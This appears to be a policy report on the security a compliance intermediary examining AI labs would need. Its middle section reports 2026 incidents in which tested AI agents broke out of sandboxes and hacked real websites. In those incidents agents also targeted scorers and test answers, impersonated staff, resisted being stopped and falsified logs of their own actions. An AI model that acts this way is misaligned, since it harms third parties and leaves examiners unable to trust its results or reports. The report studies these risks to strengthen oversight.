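In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They parked a hired car at a hotel next to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wi-fi network. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Dutch military intelligence caught the men on 13 April and expelled them, and the Dutch government published the details in October. The operation suggests that a determined state will go beyond attacks over the internet and send people in person.

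The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held background checks on people who worked for many government agencies, though it is not a regulator. Intruders stole records from these checks on 21.5 million people, along with 4.2 million personnel files and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. According to a 2016 congressional report, OPM found one intruder in March 2014 and removed it that May, but did not notice that another had entered using a contractor's login. OPM discovered the larger theft only in April 2015. Its inspector general had warned of serious weaknesses for years. The affected agencies could not simply withdraw, so the government eventually moved the investigations to the Defense Department.

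The Treasury intrusion of December 2024 came through BeyondTrust, a supplier whose software let technicians help staff remotely. The attackers obtained a key to that service and used it to reach employees' computers and unclassified documents. Murphy and Bleiberg report that one of the computers belonged to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen. CNN reported that the attackers also reached the office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Companies give that office confidential details of their owners and technology, and AI developers that take foreign money may have to do so too. The Treasury blamed hackers working for the Chinese state, which China denied, and in January 2025 it sanctioned one man, Yin Kecheng.

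| Body | Material held | Officially named attacker | Entry route | Time to detection | Confirmed loss | Response of the organisations concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | Banks' finances and examination material | None | Service account with administrator's privileges | 21 months | Access to about 150,000 emails; no public proof of copying | Some large banks paused electronic sharing; on-site examination continued |
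| EMA | Rival vaccine makers' applications | None | One IT application; details unpublished | Unpublished | Theft and leak of documents, some in manipulated form | Companies kept applying |
| SEC (EDGAR) | Unpublished company results | Two Ukrainians, whom prosecutors charged | Flaw in the test-filing system; phishing and malware alleged | Within 2016; exact time unclear | Theft of thousands of files, according to the indictment | Companies kept filing |
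| CISA (CSAT) | Chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans | None | Ivanti remote-access device | About three days | Possible access; no evidence of copying | Unclear, as the duty to submit had already expired |
| OPCW | Chemical weapons investigations | Russia's GRU | Attempt on wi-fi from a parked car | Stopped during the attempt | None | No known withdrawal |
| OPM | Government workers' records and background checks | None formally; the US intelligence chief called China the leading suspect | Contractor's login | Nearly a year for the larger theft | Theft of records on some 22 million people | Government moved investigations elsewhere |
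| US Treasury | Investment reviews and sanctions work, among much else | Hackers working for the Chinese state | Stolen key to a supplier's support service | Supplier gave the warning; start date not in the Treasury's notice | Access to unclassified documents; access to investment reviews reported but not officially confirmed | No known withdrawal |

### Did public status bring strong security?

Public bodies have legal duties to protect information, regular audits and, in some cases, help from intelligence agencies. Yet the head of the OCC and the inspectors general at the SEC and OPM described basic weaknesses in their agencies' security. CISA, which sets security requirements for other agencies, was breached through a type of attack it had just warned them about.

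Good audit results did not mean that an agency was safe. The OCC was rated Level 4 out of five in its security audit for fiscal year 2025, the year Microsoft found the intruder, though the rating may partly reflect improvements made after the discovery. In April 2025 a security company confirmed that it had found no advanced attackers on the OCC's on-premise network, but the breach was in cloud-based email. The OCC did not start aligning its own controls with the programme its examiners use to assess banks until fiscal year 2026.

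Later checks also missed a flaw in BankNet, the portal through which banks send files to the OCC. After the email breach, the OCC asked Mandiant, a security company, to review the portal and planned a similar review by CrowdStrike. In February 2026 an independent researcher found the flaw, which also affected several related systems. The OCC (2026) fixed it the next day and took the systems offline while it checked months of activity logs. It concluded that only the researcher had got in and that no data had left the systems.

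Federal agencies may look worse than private companies partly because they must report major incidents to Congress, whereas a consultancy can often keep a breach secret. Like the audit firm cases, these cases were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often breaches happen. Deloitte and the law firms also had weaknesses, so the record doesn't show that public bodies are less secure than private ones.

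Public status did help the OPCW in The Hague, where a capable intelligence service watched for foreign spies nearby and the Dutch government could expel them. An AI examiner would benefit from similar protection, but a small nonprofit might not get it unless a government treated an attack on it as an attack on the country. At CISA, encryption and separately held keys probably kept the plants' assessments safe after the outer defence failed.

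The way a body protects its files therefore needs examining even if the body is public. An AI intermediary should at least have to meet the security standards it applies to labs, and somebody other than its own staff should check that it does.

### Did the breaches reduce cooperation?

The OCC case is the only one of the seven with clear evidence that regulated companies held back information after the breach. In the other six, companies either kept sharing information or had no realistic choice. A breach can reduce cooperation, but these cases do not show that it usually does.

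The banks reacted under unusual conditions. Large banks have policies for cutting off suppliers that suffer a breach, and they applied these to their regulator. They could also satisfy the examiners another way, by letting them read the files at the bank. SIFMA's letter shows that some banks were still reconnecting in June 2025, four months after the discovery. Their reaction caused disruption, but the new arrangements may be safer than the old ones, and the examiners kept their legal powers.

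Slow notification probably made the distrust worse. The OCC took eight weeks after confirming the intrusion to announce that it involved highly sensitive bank information, CISA took about five months to warn the chemical plants, and the SEC waited until the following year to announce its breach. Regulators sometimes need time to investigate or to avoid alerting the culprit, but a bank can't change a stolen password or fix an exposed weakness it doesn't know about. Prompt warnings would matter even more for an AI intermediary, because most labs currently cooperate by choice.

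The danger for AI oversight is therefore greater than the bank case suggests. If examiners read files on site, as METR's embedded staff at Anthropic already do, a lab worried about a breach could keep its examiner without sending out more files.

A lab could also use a minor breach as an excuse to end an inconvenient investigation. The banks had good reason to worry, but their lobbyists also asked for lighter examinations in the same letter. If a breach automatically suspended all oversight, a lab with something to hide would gain from every leak. It would be better to suspend file transfers and let evaluators continue on site.

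### Where AI labs' secrets are different

Most of the material in these cases either loses value quickly, like unpublished results, or describes something its owner can change, like a chemical plant's fence. But a lab can't take back a training recipe that a competitor has learned. The vaccine applications are a closer comparison because they described how to make a valuable product, but patents gave those companies some protection after a leak, while AI labs rely more on secrecy.

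The attackers' interests may also differ. Nobody has shown that the OCC's intruder used the emails against a bank, but that is weak evidence of what a foreign service would do with an AI lab's methods. It could quietly pass them to a developer in its own country, and the lab might see only that a rival had improved faster than expected.

An AI intermediary would have some advantages over a national regulator. The OCC has about 2,000 examiners and receives material from around 1,000 institutions, so it needs systems that many people can use every day. A body with a few dozen evaluators and five clients could limit each file to two or three people and keep the most sensitive work off email. After a breach, it would also know quickly whom to warn. But it would have far less money for security.

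## What have failures at suppliers shared by several AI labs shown?

Two companies that worked for several AI labs had serious failures in 2026. Hackers breached Mercor, which supplies labs with training data. Irregular, which tests models for security risks, mistakenly left test systems connected to the internet, and the models being tested broke into real organisations. Both companies handle confidential work for competing labs, as a compliance intermediary would, though neither checks whether labs keep their safety commitments.

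### Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to produce data that improves AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The data a lab orders can reveal its methods, because the tasks and marking instructions show which abilities the lab is trying to improve.

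The attackers reached Mercor through third-party software. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* traces the attack to 19 March 2026, when a criminal group called TeamPCP published a tampered version of Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for security flaws. The build process for LiteLLM, an open-source program for sending requests to different AI models, automatically installed Trivy. This let TeamPCP steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials and release two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. The group collected secrets from a large number of organisations in only about 40 minutes. The security company Hudson Rock linked the stolen files to 2,488 corporate domains, although another company, CloudSEK, stressed that its own similar count measured exposure, not confirmed breaches.

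TeamPCP probably did not single out Mercor because of its clients, since the attack hit organisations of every kind. The case is therefore evidence that one break-in can expose several labs, but not that attackers prefer suppliers that serve several labs. As in the MOVEit attack, software that clients might never have used themselves put their data at risk.

Someone using the name of the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's files, but GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP. Mercor then confirmed the breach on 31 March and said it might have exposed sensitive company and user data. Futurism describes a sample of the files that the news site TechCrunch reviewed. Longer lists of stolen material come from people suing Mercor and from the *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) of Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe, a law firm looking for clients.

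| Material | Who says hackers took it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified company and user data | Mercor | Mercor says the breach may have exposed it |
| References to Slack messages; videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems | TechCrunch, from a sample | Reporters saw it, but the sample is only allegedly from Mercor |
| Four terabytes of data in all | Someone using the Lapsus$ name | Unconfirmed |
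| Job interview recordings, facial biometric data, screenshots of contractors' computers | Contractors suing Mercor | Alleged; Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims |
| Source code and access keys | Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe | The firm says only that the breach may have compromised them |
| Labs' training methods | Press reports of the labs' fears | Feared but unconfirmed |

The last row matters most to the labs and has the weakest evidence. The Next Web (2026), relaying Wired, wrote that the hackers might have taken "the blueprints" for some of the world's most powerful models, which goes well beyond anything Mercor has confirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a spokesperson confirmed the pause, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Press reports say Meta feared exposing its training methods to rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic also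 had to check whether the breach had exposed their training data, so three competitors were dealing with the same break-in at a supplier at the same time.

By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits. Some plaintiffs allege that Mercor shared recordings of their computer screens with its clients, and that it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor calls the claims speculative. If these allegations are true, a shared supplier can pass one company's material to another without a hack. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly fear the same from embedded evaluators.

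A lab also can't rely on a supplier's assurance that it has cleaned up after a breach. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, described a large technology company in the LiteLLM data that said it had replaced all its stolen credentials. He tested them, as the company's rules for outside researchers allowed, and nearly all still worked.

Investors do not seem to have punished Mercor much. According to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), Mercor lost its business with Meta because of the breach, but by July it was in talks at a valuation of $20 billion, up from $10 billion at the time. As with Deloitte, losing business seems to have been a weak penalty for a breach.

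### Irregular

Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests unreleased models for leading labs to see how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the test that caused most of the problems. The model had to help a malicious employee of a simulated medium-sized company get at sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company without realising that it matched a real website's address. The simulated company existed only inside Irregular's network, but Irregular had mistakenly left the test systems connected to the internet. In a few runs, models attacked the real website instead of the simulated company.

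Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But it works for several labs and runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, so even a rare failure was likely to happen eventually.

Anthropic's models compromised three real organisations, and in one of those incidents a malicious software package ran on 15 real systems, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model broke into one website and operated the site with login details it had found. Meta's model hacked one outside service. Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three companies and then stopped, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which relays reporting by The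 Verge. These incidents had at most eight victims, and probably fewer, because Irregular says different models attacked the same site.

Irregular says that all four labs' disclosures concern "the same underlying issue". This is convincing about the cause, since *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) also attributes Google's cases to the test-environment defects that had affected the other labs. It describes the models' behaviour less convincingly. An Irregular spokesperson said the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action", but Anthropic said its model went to "extensive lengths" in the attack that spread the malicious package.

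Irregular's failure harmed outsiders whose websites the models attacked, but it was not a theft of labs' secrets. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data, and OpenAI's account describes a badly set-up test with no intruder. The failure shows that one mistake by an examiner can involve four competing labs at once, because the examiner uses the same test on all of them.

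It also raises doubts about how quickly an examiner would notice a real thief. Irregular explains that its logs are full of apparent attacks because the models are supposed to carry them out, and that ordinary monitoring software flags much of the models' legitimate activity. A spy's activity inside such a network could be mistaken for a test. A body that runs cyber tests should therefore keep them on separate systems from its clients' files.

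### How the news came out

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Models enter outside systems during Irregular's tests |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three cases |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| First week of August | Meta confirms a case |
| 7 August | Martin reports that Irregular won't say whether other clients were affected |
| 18 September | Google's cases become public |
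| By 19 September | Irregular confirms that the four labs' cases were one issue |

At least eight weeks passed between the incidents and Irregular's warning to OpenAI, and another seven between the first lab's disclosure and the last. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the press had been reporting the cases for months as separate breakouts. Anyone making policy in August had good reason to believe that four labs had independently lost control of their models. It was closer to the truth that one supplier had misconfigured a test, which is a much less alarming event.

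The labs knew more than the public did. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, and OpenAI said in its 4 August account that Irregular had informed it of related incidents at other labs. But each lab disclosed only its own part. Irregular said it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly before giving its own account, out of respect for their processes. Irregular knew the most about the incidents, but it depended on the labs for its income and so had little reason to speak before they did.

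Google waited longest and disclosed its cases only after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. The company told the newspaper it had not considered them an example of misalignment. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time. That may be a fair judgement of the model, but an AI system had still entered three companies' websites without permission, and whether the model was misaligned doesn't affect whether those companies should be told promptly.

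A compliance intermediary would have the same difficulty if it promised confidentiality to each lab separately. After a breach, it might be allowed to tell each client only about that client's files, so no client could judge how serious the whole breach was. Unless contracts or the law set a deadline for warning everyone, the slowest client could delay the warning to the others. OpenAI has said it will review how outside testers notify it of incidents, but its procedures can't fix the problem for the other labs.

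### When the system under examination attacks

An examiner of AI models faces a threat that a financial auditor doesn't, because the model being tested may be able to attack the examiner. It may do so to get material that would help it pass the test, so the threat exists even if no spy or rival wants the examiner's files.

Government examiners have had trouble containing models too. In July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests on models that included two labs' most capable. In ten of those tests, it found 19 cases in which an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) went beyond the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17, mostly in one sustained line of activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. UK AISI had deliberately connected these tests to the internet to make them realistic. It noticed unusual data transfers on the fourth day and contained the activity in about an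 hour, far faster than Irregular, but did not tell OpenAI until six days later.

According to OpenAI, its model in that incident used an access credential that another lab's agent had left where anyone could find it. The damage was slight, but an examiner that tests rival labs' models together may let one model benefit from what another has done. Stopping an agent partway can also be difficult. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic reviewed the same episode and had great trouble getting Mythos 5 to abandon its attack, even though it told the model that real people were involved.

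The attack earlier that month on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, is the clearest case of agents going after test material. OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym when agents escaped their test environment and broke into the platform. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automatic scorer worked. The initial explanation had been that the agents wanted the answers, as Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* recounts. About 700 agents took part, and many of those that had started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible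 to complete honestly.

If Wijk and colleagues are right, an examiner has to protect not only its questions and answers but also the programs that mark the tests and any description of how they work. It also has to protect its records of the tests, because agents in the Hugging Face case looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An examiner that relied on those logs could reach the wrong conclusion without knowing they had been falsified.

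OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information, and Fortune (2026) reports criticism that the investigators had only six days at the company's offices. But they saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so their finding about motive is better supported than the first explanation was. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* argues that the agents treated Hugging Face as a "shortcut", and that other companies providing shared infrastructure could become targets for the same reason. A compliance intermediary that kept the tests for several labs' models would be one of those companies.

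In October, AI agents targeted Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test for AI. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, had told agents to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist and never to give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website on 20 October, looking for administrators' login details and records of past tests. Some pretended to be Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently confirmed this.

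Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three such events that month and says that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch noticed the first one while it was happening, and Trajectory Labs warned Epoch the next morning. The two organizations agreed to continue the tests on a copy of the site, but some agents returned to the real site. Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs has since admitted that it lacked Epoch's permission at the start and now recommends strictly isolated test environments.

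Trajectory Labs had designed the task to be impossible and had urged the agents on, so the Epoch case is little evidence of how often models would behave this way in an ordinary examination. But examiners sometimes set impossible tasks by accident, as happened with ExploitGym, and they also set them deliberately to see whether a model will cheat. An examiner is therefore more likely than most organisations to create conditions in which an agent looks for another way to pass.

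The agents in these cases sought tests and scoring methods, which an examiner has to keep, so deleting labs' secrets would not remove this threat. The danger also grows with the number of clients. If an intermediary used one set of secret tests for five labs and a model obtained them, the intermediary could no longer fully trust the results for any lab. Separate tests for each lab would limit the damage, but they would cost more and make the labs harder to compare.

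Examiners may also leak secrets by using AI themselves. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in free API credits, which pay for access to models over the internet. In an investigation of OpenAI, OpenAI's models could read the records without revealing anything new to the company. But if an intermediary used one lab's model to read a rival's files, it could reveal the rival's secrets to that lab, unless it ran the model on computers the lab could not access.

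## What security would such a body need against a state intelligence service?

An intermediary that keeps private reports on several AI labs should expect an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service. Defending against one requires level 4 of 5 on the security scale most often used for AI labs. Level 5 is for the few operations that the most capable states care about most, and a small organisation probably can't reach it. The body should therefore avoid holding anything likely to attract such an operation, above all model weights and complete training code.

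### RAND's grades of attacker

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) based on written sources and interviews with 32 experts. The scale grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Each grade has a matching security level (SL).

| Attacker | Approximate size of one operation | Typical examples | Level that should stop it |
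|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | SL4 |
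| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | Top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, RAND's second-highest category of attack, so a body with comparable reports on five labs could easily be among the targets. Even SL5, RAND's highest security level, does not guarantee protection. RAND defines it as security that could "plausibly" be claimed to stop most operations at OC5, the highest category of attack.

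To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and had experts rate how feasible each was for each grade of attacker. Two apply directly to an outside examiner: attacks on vendors that have access to information, and attacks on copies of data that are less secure than the original. The experts agreed far more about what amateurs and criminals could do than about what states could do. RAND warned that it might be underestimating states, because most of their operations stay secret and they can reuse tools they have already paid for.

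RAND also assumed that the spies were foreign. An organisation would find it much harder to protect itself from its own government, which can use state power against it.

### What changes from SL3 to SL5

The 2024 scale was designed for model weights, which a lab can keep on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended it to unpublished methods, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. This version suits an intermediary better, because examiners mostly receive documents, code and explanations from staff. The paper lists 44 kinds of attack, including some that matter little for weights, such as getting someone to reveal a secret in conversation or reading a screen over their shoulder.

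At level 3, an organisation classifies its documents by sensitivity, divides its network into sections and bans personal devices from sensitive work. It keeps a list of who may see each group of secrets and monitors staff accounts for unusual behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect employees to notice the inconvenience but think an ordinary company could manage these measures.

At Level 4, the most important systems have no connection to outside networks, and opening highly sensitive material takes two people. Rooms are shielded against radio signals and eavesdropping. Staff report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and are checked when they leave secure areas. The organisation also stops using AI coding assistants that run on another organisation's computers, which would affect an examiner that relies on AI to read large numbers of records.

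Level 5 confines the most sensitive work to isolated, physically hardened sites. Nobody may work on more than one of the most sensitive groups of secrets, and each group has its own suppliers. Staff need government clearance or an equivalent, and may have to live on site. The rules allow no exceptions, even when a system fails. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these measures would need government support and years of preparation.

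Engineers are now trying to turn SL5 into a usable standard. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip suppliers and national security officials. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) set out a first version in May 2026. It argues that AI data centres need their own standard, one that engineers can update and that slows research no more than necessary. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. An examiner's office is much smaller than a data centre, but it would face many of the same attackers.

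### What the labs claim

No leading lab is publicly known to have reached SL5. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its models in May 2025, it explicitly did not claim to be able to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended protection at roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were, but didn't show what the company had achieved.

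There are few outside assessments of labs' security because labs keep the details of their defences secret. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. RAND's benchmark for SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, so any lab where researchers did this would fail that part of SL2.

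### Checkpoints or documents: the Access–Risk Matrix

RAND's levels show how strong a defence should be, but not which risks come with a particular kind of examination. Hurel and colleagues address this in their paper for RUSI. They sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how a lab built a model to build a similar one.
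- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for instance by removing its safeguards.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone uses an evaluator's stolen login.
- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the work has finished, and someone exploits it.

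Weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, is treated as a possible result of the other dangers. The matrix rates eight kinds of access for each danger. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps considerably, and "low" means it helps only a little.

One evaluator might study the internals of several checkpoints for signs of deception, while another reads documents to confirm that the lab ran the tests it promised. The matrix has no row for documents in general, so the second evaluator's rating depends on what the documents contain.

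| Danger | Reads the inside of checkpoints | Reads test results | Reads records of training data and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Not rated | Not rated |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | Medium | High |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Low | Medium |
| Safety bypass | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | High | High | High |
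| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

An attacker could steal the model through an evaluator who holds its checkpoints. Hurel and colleagues recommend that such evaluators work in an environment that files can't leave, where each session is recorded and logins expire automatically. The rating for model theft would fall to medium if the evaluator only needed to query the checkpoints. If the evaluator needed to retrain them, the ratings for manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation and access persistence would rise to high.

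A lab shouldn't assume that giving an evaluator only documents is the safe option. An evaluator without the model checkpoints can't leak the model, but the risk of accidental exposure is still high, so they need secure storage, training and a duty to report mistakes quickly. If the documents explain how the lab trains its models, an evaluator who has them poses a greater risk of capability reconstruction than one who has the checkpoints.

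Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and much of their evidence is expert opinion. The matrix also leaves out concentration risk, since its ratings stay the same whether an evaluator works for one lab or five. Their list of safeguards makes the developer responsible for every technical measure. That makes sense while evaluators work on a lab's computers, but an intermediary needs its own technical safeguards for the reports it keeps afterwards.

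### What the body should have in place

The following requirements draw on RAND's and RUSI's work and on the breaches at audit firms, regulators and suppliers.

| Requirement | Attack it answers | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A network for clients' files with no link to the internet or to systems used for testing models | Remote hacking; a model that escapes from a test | Someone brings in malicious software on a device or in a file |
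| Login with a physical security key | Phishing and stolen passwords | A thief steals the digital token that keeps a user logged in |
| Two people's approval to open or move the most sensitive files | One dishonest employee or one hijacked account | Two people work together, or one remembers what they read |
| Separate staff, storage and encryption keys for each lab | One break-in that exposes every client | Someone still has to compare the labs |
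| Staff vetting, and a waiting period before moving between a lab and the body | Planted or blackmailed employees; leaks to a new employer | A trained spy has a clean record |
| Checks on software, equipment and service suppliers | Tampered products and hacked contractors | A reliable supplier suffers a breach later |
| Activity logs that the body's own administrators can't alter | An intruder or insider who hides their tracks | Nobody reads the logs |
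| Regular attack tests by outsiders | Weaknesses that the body's own staff have missed | The testers overlook something too |

The body should first isolate its network from outside networks, because most spies would rather work from a distance. Isolated networks can still be attacked. RAND includes ways of reaching them among its 38 attacks, and notes that a $180 USB cable can give someone full remote control of a device. Files also have to get in and out, so the body could receive them on one computer, check them there, and move them across on equipment reserved for that purpose.

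Security keys would have helped against the stolen passwords that let hackers into newswires, a law firm and reportedly Deloitte. They offer less protection against the theft of tokens, which websites use to recognize a user who has already logged in. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in August 2025, hackers stole tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to copy large amounts of data that other companies kept with Salesforce. Tokens for an examiner's systems should expire within hours and work only on approved devices.

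Separate compartments would do most to reduce concentration risk. At level 3 of the scheme by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, compartments depend mainly on access lists and separate confidentiality agreements. At level 4, encryption and the operating system keep them apart, so even an administrator in one compartment can't read another's files. An intermediary should have that technical separation from the beginning, because attackers got into the OCC, and reportedly Deloitte, through an administrator's account. An intermediary that compares labs can't follow level 5's ban on working in more than one compartment, but it could let two or three people read the finished reports without access to the raw files.

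Logs need similar protection from administrators. The body's computers should send each entry straight to storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow deletion, and someone outside the computing team should run that storage. After a breach, clients could then be more confident in the body's account of which files the intruder opened.

Several simpler precautions would stop attacks that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts considered feasible even for amateurs, such as those exploiting leaked passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. Expertise doesn't guarantee protection against them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the company's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report behind the scale, but Irregular still left its test systems connected to the internet by mistake.

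### How this compares with government rules

American rules for sensitive government data already include many of these requirements. NIST, the federal standards agency, wrote SP 800-171 for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. The version the Defense Department adopted to certify its contractors has 110 requirements, including a second login step, staff screening and protection of logs against tampering. SP 800-172 adds measures against patient, well-resourced attackers, such as two-person approval for critical operations, stronger isolation, simulated attacks and a security team on duty at all hours.

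An intermediary could use both documents as a starting point, since outside assessors already know how to check compliance with them. But the documents protect the government's information, not competing companies' secrets, so they don't require a separate compartment for each client. A contractor could also meet SP 800-171 in full and still be an easy target for a determined foreign intelligence service.

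Classified material needs more protection. American agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence in accredited rooms known as SCIFs, which ban phones and have controlled entry, alarms, soundproofing and, where necessary, shielding against electronic signals. These rooms resemble the workplaces at RAND's levels 4 and 5, but a nonprofit needs a government sponsor to get one accredited, and the government sets the rules for who may enter. That might suit an American body serving American labs, but a Chinese lab would have good reason to object.

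Newer AI standards leave a gap between ordinary and classified protection. In a January 2026 draft on securing predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes a breach would have a "moderate" impact and builds on the matching set of controls. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned draft, starts from the Defense Department's rules for cloud services that hold Secret information and adds controls for AI development. An intermediary's private reports probably need protection somewhere between the two, but nobody has written a standard for them.

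Someone also has to check that the body follows the rules it adopts. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, and identified four necessary elements: capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, verification, and enforcement. An intermediary that only published a list of controls would have clear requirements but none of the other three. Hurel and colleagues suggest assessing an evaluator's security before it gets access. This would be a good minimum if the lab or an independent assessor could refuse access to a body that failed.

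### Can a small nonprofit afford it?

No one has published an estimate of what SL4 would cost an AI examiner, but the Defense Department's certification rules give some idea. The department estimated that a small contractor would spend about $2.7 million to introduce the 24 requirements it had selected from SP 800-172, and about $490,000 a year to maintain them. It assumed the contractor already met SP 800-171, so an organisation starting from nothing would pay more. Shielded rooms and intensive staff vetting would cost extra.

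METR announced in 2024 that it had secured about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. The initial cost alone would have been about a sixth of that. METR has probably raised more since, and it would not need every measure on the list. But by RAND's definition, a state could spend up to $10 million on a single OC4 operation against it.

Staff may be harder to pay for than equipment. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one security analyst on duty at all times takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. In a nonprofit of 40, that would be one employee in eight, and the body would also need people to manage the network and vet recruits. An outside company could do the monitoring for less, but it would be another supplier with access to the body's systems.

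An examiner has one advantage over a lab in that no customers need to reach its archive online. RAND points out that labs have trouble isolating their models because customers need access at all hours. An examiner can disconnect its archive, close it at night and accept a day's delay when something looks wrong.

A well-funded nonprofit could therefore realistically meet level 3 throughout, and it could probably afford level 4 for one or two rooms and a small archive. The examination can take place on the labs' computers, as METR's work inside Anthropic does. A government body can spend more. The British government, for example, put £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI. Level 5 would strain even that budget, and it requires clearances and secure supply chains that money alone wouldn't provide.

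A new intermediary should also spend early on shielded rooms and vetting programmes, which take a long time to set up, so that they are ready before it accepts its most sensitive material. If labs send their files first and the body improves its security later, spies will have a long period in which to steal the files while its defences are weakest.

### Should the body match its best-protected client?

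A simple rule would require the body to be at least as secure as the most secure lab it examines. No lab would then have to send its secrets somewhere less secure than its own systems, and a lab with weak security couldn't set the standard for everyone.

But organisations don't protect everything at the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. If the rule required an examiner to match the lab's highest level, an examiner that had never held any weights would have to spend heavily on protecting documents that the lab itself guarded less carefully. If the examiner only had to match the lab's protection of similar documents, level 2 might be enough, even though its archive also covered four other labs. Labs also don't publish their precise levels, so the examiner might not know what it had to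 match.

Setting the rule by type of material would be better. Anything from a lab should get at least the protection it had there. Reports that combine several labs' secrets should get more, since the attacker's gain from one break-in grows with the number of clients. A body that has only one client and holds a few pages of conclusions could reasonably protect them less than that client protects its own research.

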